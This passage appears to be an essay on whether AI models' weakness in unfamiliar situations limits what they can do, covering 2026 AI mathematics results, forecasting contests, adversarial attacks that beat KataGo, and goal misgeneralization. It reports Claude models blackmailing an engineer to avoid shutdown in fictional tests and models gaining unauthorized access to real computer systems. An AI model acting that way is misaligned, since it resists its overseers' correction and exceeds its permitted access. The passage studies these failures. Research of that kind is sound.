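The AI could not plausibly have retrieved its proof. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had shared a draft proof with colleagues months earlier, but in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls it a completely different argument from the AI's.

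In October, an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) wrote up the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the usual methods take time roughly proportional to n². All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two of n places, and the usual methods take time roughly proportional to n³. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower these exponents, and had used the assumptions to argue that many other problems are slow to solve. The new methods lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

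For 3SUM, the new method divides the running time by about n^0.0008, where n is how many numbers the input contains. With a million numbers, this reduces the time by about 1%, ignoring any extra work the method requires. Halving the time would require an n with 377 digits. The methods have no practical use, but they show that the assumptions are false. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, whereas this result contradicted what the model would have found in most of the literature.

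The third result concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption systems are secure only if certain problems about lattices are hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model found, with proofs checked in Lean. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems.

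The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For n = 1,000, a quasi-polynomial running time such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 steps, while an exponential running time of 2^n is about 10^301. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the current US standards.

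### How many problems the models tried

The best figures on failed attempts are for OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), a release of results from an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried. Someone who read only the published papers could easily think the model solves most of what it attempts. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so a rate means little without the list of problems.

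Massive search does not seem to explain these results. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Leech and colleagues say this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used for earlier work. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest to find by search because a program can test candidates one by one.

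The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Williams quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. Anthropic therefore can't be accused of picking it after the fact because it happened to be solvable. But at least one earlier attempt failed, when Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and Claude found a related new result instead. Without a count like OpenAI's, we can't tell how often Anthropic's models succeed on problems of this difficulty.

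### What people contributed

Alpöge had studied the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He chose the general approach and found a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together. Claude then did much of the work of extending them to the full problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts the months of expert guidance Claude received with OpenAI's single prompts.

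Persiflage suspects that the success came partly from Alpöge's skill and partly from better models and more computing, but does not know how much each contributed. He borrows a comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt. The Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, must contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in the comparison Alpöge takes that book off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. It also makes the search sound easier than it was, because almost every book in the library is nonsense and nobody could find the proof by browsing.

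A defender of the deficit view can therefore say that a person supplied the original idea and the model supplied technique. That is harder to say about the 3SUM result. Vassilevska Williams (2026) explains in a note on the write-up that the model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. It is also harder to say about OpenAI's single-prompt results, although people still chose the problems.

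### Whether the methods were new

Some of the year's results clearly extended existing work. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, proved that smoothly forced fluid equations can break down in finite time. In a post that month, Tao (2026) wrote that this pushed further an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that experts had expected their strategy, among others, to work. The strategy is to build an approximate solution on a computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

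The Riemann proof is harder to judge. After a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with highly symmetric functions. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model that has read all of that literature has an obvious advantage over a person who has read a small part of it.

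*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can rise. The proof obtains this estimate through a very long chain of "theta lifts", an established way of turning one symmetric function into another. The chain imitates Sergei Stepanov's older argument for a related problem, which has polynomials in place of whole numbers. The proof therefore combines known methods in a way that may well be new.

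Williams quotes an interview from March 2026 in which Tao said a proof would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Making such a connection is also recombination, but mathematicians value it as much as almost anything they do. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains such ideas, and McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

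Most of the proof's length was evidently unnecessary, so the length doesn't by itself show that the model succeeded by brute force. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that within five days Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, still a draft, lists the published results the proof relies on, which should make it easier to see what the model added.

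De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, which this one does not yet do. That is a serious complaint about its value to mathematics, but it matters less for judging whether the system succeeded, because a system can solve a problem by a method nobody understands.

The deficit view predicts that models succeed only close to known work. Testing this requires a measure of closeness fixed in advance, and earlier forecasts provide a crude one. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. A panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.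 By this measure the proof was far from known work, but the forecasts may have reflected how much labour the problem required as well as how new the ideas had to be.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, too, the answers don't exist when a model is trained. A forecaster must give a probability before the event, so a model can't try many answers against a checker until one passes. Tournaments also count failures as well as successes.

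AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Luck can greatly affect the result of a single contest, and the winners were the best of many entrants.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a better comparison. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

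The tie is evidence against the idea that models do well only where a computer can check their answers instantly. It is weaker evidence about truly unfamiliar situations, because many forecasting questions resemble earlier ones, and a forecaster can do fairly well by estimating how often similar things have happened, then adjusting for the news. Critics could fairly call that interpolation, though professional forecasters do it too. The superforecasters' 10% forecast for another Millennium problem suggests that people also find it hard to predict events with few precedents.

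### Why ability is uneven

These successes are hard to reconcile with Sutskever's observation in November 2025 that a model can pass very hard tests and then reintroduce a bug it has just fixed. He didn't say how often this happened, so it is hard to tell how much has changed. Sharma and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that strong models had become better at avoiding this by mid-2026. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in the esoteric programming languages, which it could hardly have done if it had kept undoing its own corrections. But those programs were short compared with commercial software, where a fix can break code in a distant file.

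The broader observation still held in 2026. In July, leading models were still advising people to walk to the car wash. In November, some models could learn a new game in fewer moves than a person, but they did clearly worse when they had to decide for themselves what to write down. But particular examples of weakness go out of date quickly, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded. Such training is easy to do in mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade the answers. Williams says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, a task no program can grade.

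Both views can explain this unevenness, so it doesn't favour either side on its own. On the deficit view, models are good at mathematics because companies trained them on an enormous number of problems, and little of that skill carries over to weddings. On the cost view, companies have paid for the skills that are cheapest to train and will pay for others later. The unevenness also depends partly on using people as the standard, since a learner with a different history will find different things hard. A proof that draws on 50 years of number theory is hard for a person because nobody can read all of it, while the car wash is easy for anyone who has washed a car.

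The car wash errors are better evidence for the deficit view than being generally bad at planning weddings would be. The models already seem to have the knowledge they need, so more facts about cars would not help.

To distinguish between the two views, testers could choose several skills that companies have no commercial reason to train, and measure them in each new generation of models. If those skills improved along with mathematics, training would be producing something general, as Amodei expects. If they stayed flat until a company bought data for them, training would be improving only the skills it targeted. Forecasting is an imperfect test because developers can train models on past questions whose outcomes they know. The esoteric programming languages were a better test, and the strongest models did well in them, but they still test programming, which companies have a commercial reason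 to train.

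## Whether dangerous competence requires handling new situations

The ceiling claim is that weakness in new situations limits what a system can do. Some people find this reassuring because a system that fails whenever something unexpected happens seems unlikely to run a large fraud or take power from a government. They are assuming that harmful work is full of unfamiliar situations and that the system will fail harmlessly when it meets one.

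### The coverage argument

Much harmful or powerful work consists of ordinary tasks, which companies can train models to do. A large fraud, for example, mostly takes bookkeeping, research on the victims and many plausible letters. As in Patel's commercial argument, developers pay for the training once and can use the result many times. He adds that how much out-of-distribution thinking a job requires depends more on the job than on AI research. Some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for much older technology to take over.

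Patel also suggests why coverage spreads quickly once somebody has paid for it. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks the lag is short because rivals can train on a leading model's answers, which are much easier to copy than its training methods. If he is right, a harmful skill that one company trains into its model could soon appear in others.

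In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that many specialized systems, which he called services, could together provide everything people expect from a general AI. One service might translate and another might design aircraft parts, while others coordinate their work. For a new kind of task, a service that develops other services builds one to handle it. A deployed translator then doesn't need to learn, because its developers can replace it with a better one. They can also pool experience from many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do. Drexler did not think this arrangement was automatically safe, and warned that such services could empower bad actors.

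In Drexler's scheme, the collection of services can adapt to a new task by building a new service, even if no single service can adapt. This works only if the new situation lasts longer than the service takes to build. A new tax form stays in use for a year or more, but a system may have to answer an opponent's surprise move within minutes.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two routes to general AI. On the task-based route, developers train systems separately for a wide range of tasks. On the generalization-based route, systems can do new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on what they learned from other tasks. Ngo expected the second route to matter for jobs like running a company, where collecting enough data to train a system directly would be hard. The ceiling claim is most plausible for such jobs and least plausible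 for harms that consist of short, repeated tasks.

### Whether one trained skill could supply the others

If an AI system is good at AI research, its developers might not need to train it on everything else. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this could work, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they produce. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, even though a network it trains on chess can't play Go. Similarly, engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control.

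Automated researchers could therefore develop an efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it to other work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. That would be plenty for an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person.

Forethought also suspects that current models' weak sample efficiency and weak generalization are "likely intertwined", which is close to the shared-cause claim. So one can accept that claim and still expect the ceiling to be temporary, provided that developers can cover AI research with training data. Code is plentiful and many experiments give a measurable result, which helps. But Forethought concedes that there is much less data on research taste (good judgement about what to try), and that skills learned through reinforcement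 learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent.

It also describes a "paradigm tax" on new inventions. Models can use the transformer well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If a model invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and the model might be worse at using its invention than at using the transformer. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because AI systems could write the missing material or improve how models learn.

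Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects that better sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no data. Programmers have left a huge record of their actual work online, but for most other tasks the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. There is no step-by-step record of how people win a knife fight or negotiate with a militia. He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because the outcome depends on what other people want, which is information the simulator lacks.

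Reed concludes that models will have to gain most of this experience in the real world. That is a good reason not to expect a model to become expert at everything inside a data centre. It is a weaker reason to expect a lasting limit on its abilities, because companies already deploy their models widely and an efficient learner would need relatively little experience. The evidence is too thin to settle how fast this could happen. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, say the data and assumptions in the debate are shakier than most people realize, and recommend more experiments.

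### Estimating what training leaves uncovered

How often will a trained system meet something that its training did not include? The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an estimate from the training data alone. It rests on the same reasoning as the earlier estimate of how often the supermarket chain would meet a fruit it had never photographed:

chance that the next situation is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

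Suppose a company has a million records of office work, and 20,000 of them are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next situation will be of an unseen kind is then about 2%. That sounds low, but over a project of 100 independent steps, the chance of meeting at least one such situation is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

More data reduces the 2% share of unseen situations, but perhaps slowly if the work involves many different rare situations. Suppose each tenfold increase in data halves that share. To get the chance of meeting an unseen situation during a 100-step project below 10%, the company would have to reduce the share to about 0.1%, which would take about 18,000 times as much data.

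The estimate depends on how broadly the company defines a kind of situation. Almost nothing is new if "a customer disputes a bill" counts as one kind, but almost everything is if each combination of customer, product and complaint counts separately. The most useful definition separates situations only when they require different actions.

Unfamiliar steps may also cluster. In an extreme case, 2% of projects might consist entirely of unfamiliar steps and the other 98% contain none. The average number of unfamiliar steps would be the same, but a system that couldn't handle any of them would still complete nearly all its projects.

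### Recovery from errors

A system that meets an unfamiliar situation may still handle it correctly, or make a mistake and then fix it. Let r be the share of unfamiliar steps from which it recovers in either way. If it never fails on familiar steps, its chance of completing the 100-step project is

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))^100

| Share of unfamiliar steps handled or repaired | Chance of completing the project |
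|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

Recovering from 90% of unfamiliar steps has the same effect as making them ten times rarer, which would take about 2,000 times as much data at the rate assumed earlier. Companies may therefore gain more from teaching a model to notice and correct its mistakes than from trying to cover every situation.

GPT-5.4 recovered well in the esoteric programming languages, as did GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in both cases feedback was fast and mistakes had minor consequences. A model will probably recover less often when feedback on a mistake arrives only months later, or when the first mistake can't be undone.

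How much recovery matters also depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who uses a model with a 13% chance of success against 1,000 separate targets can expect about 130 successes, even if the model never recovers from a mistake. But if one visible mistake would lead people to shut a system down, a plan that needs 100 correct steps will usually fail. Weakness in new situations therefore offers little protection against crimes that can be repeated easily, but more against an attempt to take control from people who are watching and can respond.

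### Opponents who look for gaps

An AI system in a serious conflict with people would face situations that are absent from its training data, because nothing like that conflict has happened before. The Good–Turing estimate would also be far too optimistic, since it assumes that new situations come from the same source as the old ones. An opponent who finds the 2% of situations that the training data doesn't cover can present the system with only those.

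Go programs provide the clearest example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read its weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

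The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect in time. Examining more positions before each move helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million. The same attack worked against other leading Go programs, and a human expert could learn to carry it out without a computer's help.

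In comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributed the flaw to a lack of coverage in training. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings are rare in those games. A ring can also fight with the groups around it in a vast number of ways, and KataGo evidently carried over too little from ordinary fights between groups. A good human player who knows about the danger can work out what to do.

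KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting program and tried two other fixes. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and they built a separate Go program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won.

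| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| After training on ring positions, end of 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| After training on further attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs worked against the attacks they were designed for. After the first repair, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but training the attacker further brought its win rate back up from 0% to 92%, with only a slight change in its strategy. Most of the successful new attacks also used rings, but of different sizes and with different stones inside. People find all these versions about equally easy to deal with. This is strong evidence for the narrow form of the no-repair claim, since the programs did not learn to handle rings in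 general from examples of some rings.

The 91% in the table comes from a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't take stones back because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's developer notes that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions for the positions in this trick didn't change, although the network receives the rule as an input. It had apparently learned to ignore the rule because the exact version so rarely matters.

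The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust.

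Results outside Go are mixed. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network on attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weakness. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training language models against an attacker that was also learning. The models became steadily better at resisting hidden malicious instructions in tests not used in training.

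The Go results suggest that people might defeat a much more capable AI system by finding gaps in its abilities. But Wang and colleagues could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A system that learns during a conflict could stop making a mistake after its first loss, and might prevent anyone from practising against a copy. KataGo was also far stronger than any human player when nobody exploited the gap.

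AI systems can look for gaps too. The lattice results of November 2026 included a new attack that an internal Claude model had found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were in security tests with their usual safeguards off, and another organization's configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. These cases show that models can find weaknesses in systems their developers never meant them to attack.

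Success at finding weaknesses in software or mathematics doesn't show that a model could win a prolonged conflict with people. Such searches suit current models because they can try many ideas and check most of them quickly. A model may be able to practise on a copy of the software, but it can't practise on a copy of a government. People who have a model's weights can practise on a copy of the model, if they do so before a conflict starts.

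### When skill carries over and good conduct does not

So far, failure in a new situation has meant failing to complete a task. But a system can also complete the task competently while doing something its developers tried to train it not to do. In one form of this, called goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no way to learn which one mattered.

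Skill may carry over to new situations more than good conduct does, for two reasons. A lack of skill causes similar failures across many tasks, since a bug can break a program whatever its purpose, while bad conduct often produces no error message and may even help complete the task. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to train skills on many kinds of tasks, whereas examples of good conduct may come from a narrower range.

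*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates a case like this at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models had learned to act as agents, sending emails and using other tools, but the great majority of their training in good conduct had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that where this training left a gap, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this explanation, a model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

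The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas, much like those in the test, in which the AI behaved well. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, totalling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

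These results partly support both views. Training on near-copies produced a narrow repair and made the test less useful for detecting problems. But training on a small amount of data that taught reasons had effects that carried over to situations quite unlike those in the data, which is the kind of broad repair that Amodei's position requires. Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

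The same examples of good conduct are compatible with different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then trained them all on the same examples of good conduct. The models could still end up with different values in new situations. Developers could not have predicted these values from the examples alone.

The security incidents show that this problem also occurs outside fictional tests. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models' hacking skills worked in a setting nobody had planned for, and their training in good conduct did not stop them from using those skills.

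Some repairs do carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already identified all these faults and could measure them. Faults that nobody has thought to test for are a harder problem, as with shortcuts in image networks. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes such faults harder to notice.

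If the deficit view were right about both skill and conduct, a system in an unfamiliar situation would be too incompetent to do much deliberate harm. But if its good conduct fails there while its skill holds up, a limit on generalization makes the system more dangerous, and wide deployment multiplies the risk. Suppose a model handles a billion sessions, and one in a thousand is unlike anything in its training in good conduct. If the model does serious harm in one in a thousand of those unfamiliar sessions, there will be 1,000 serious incidents.
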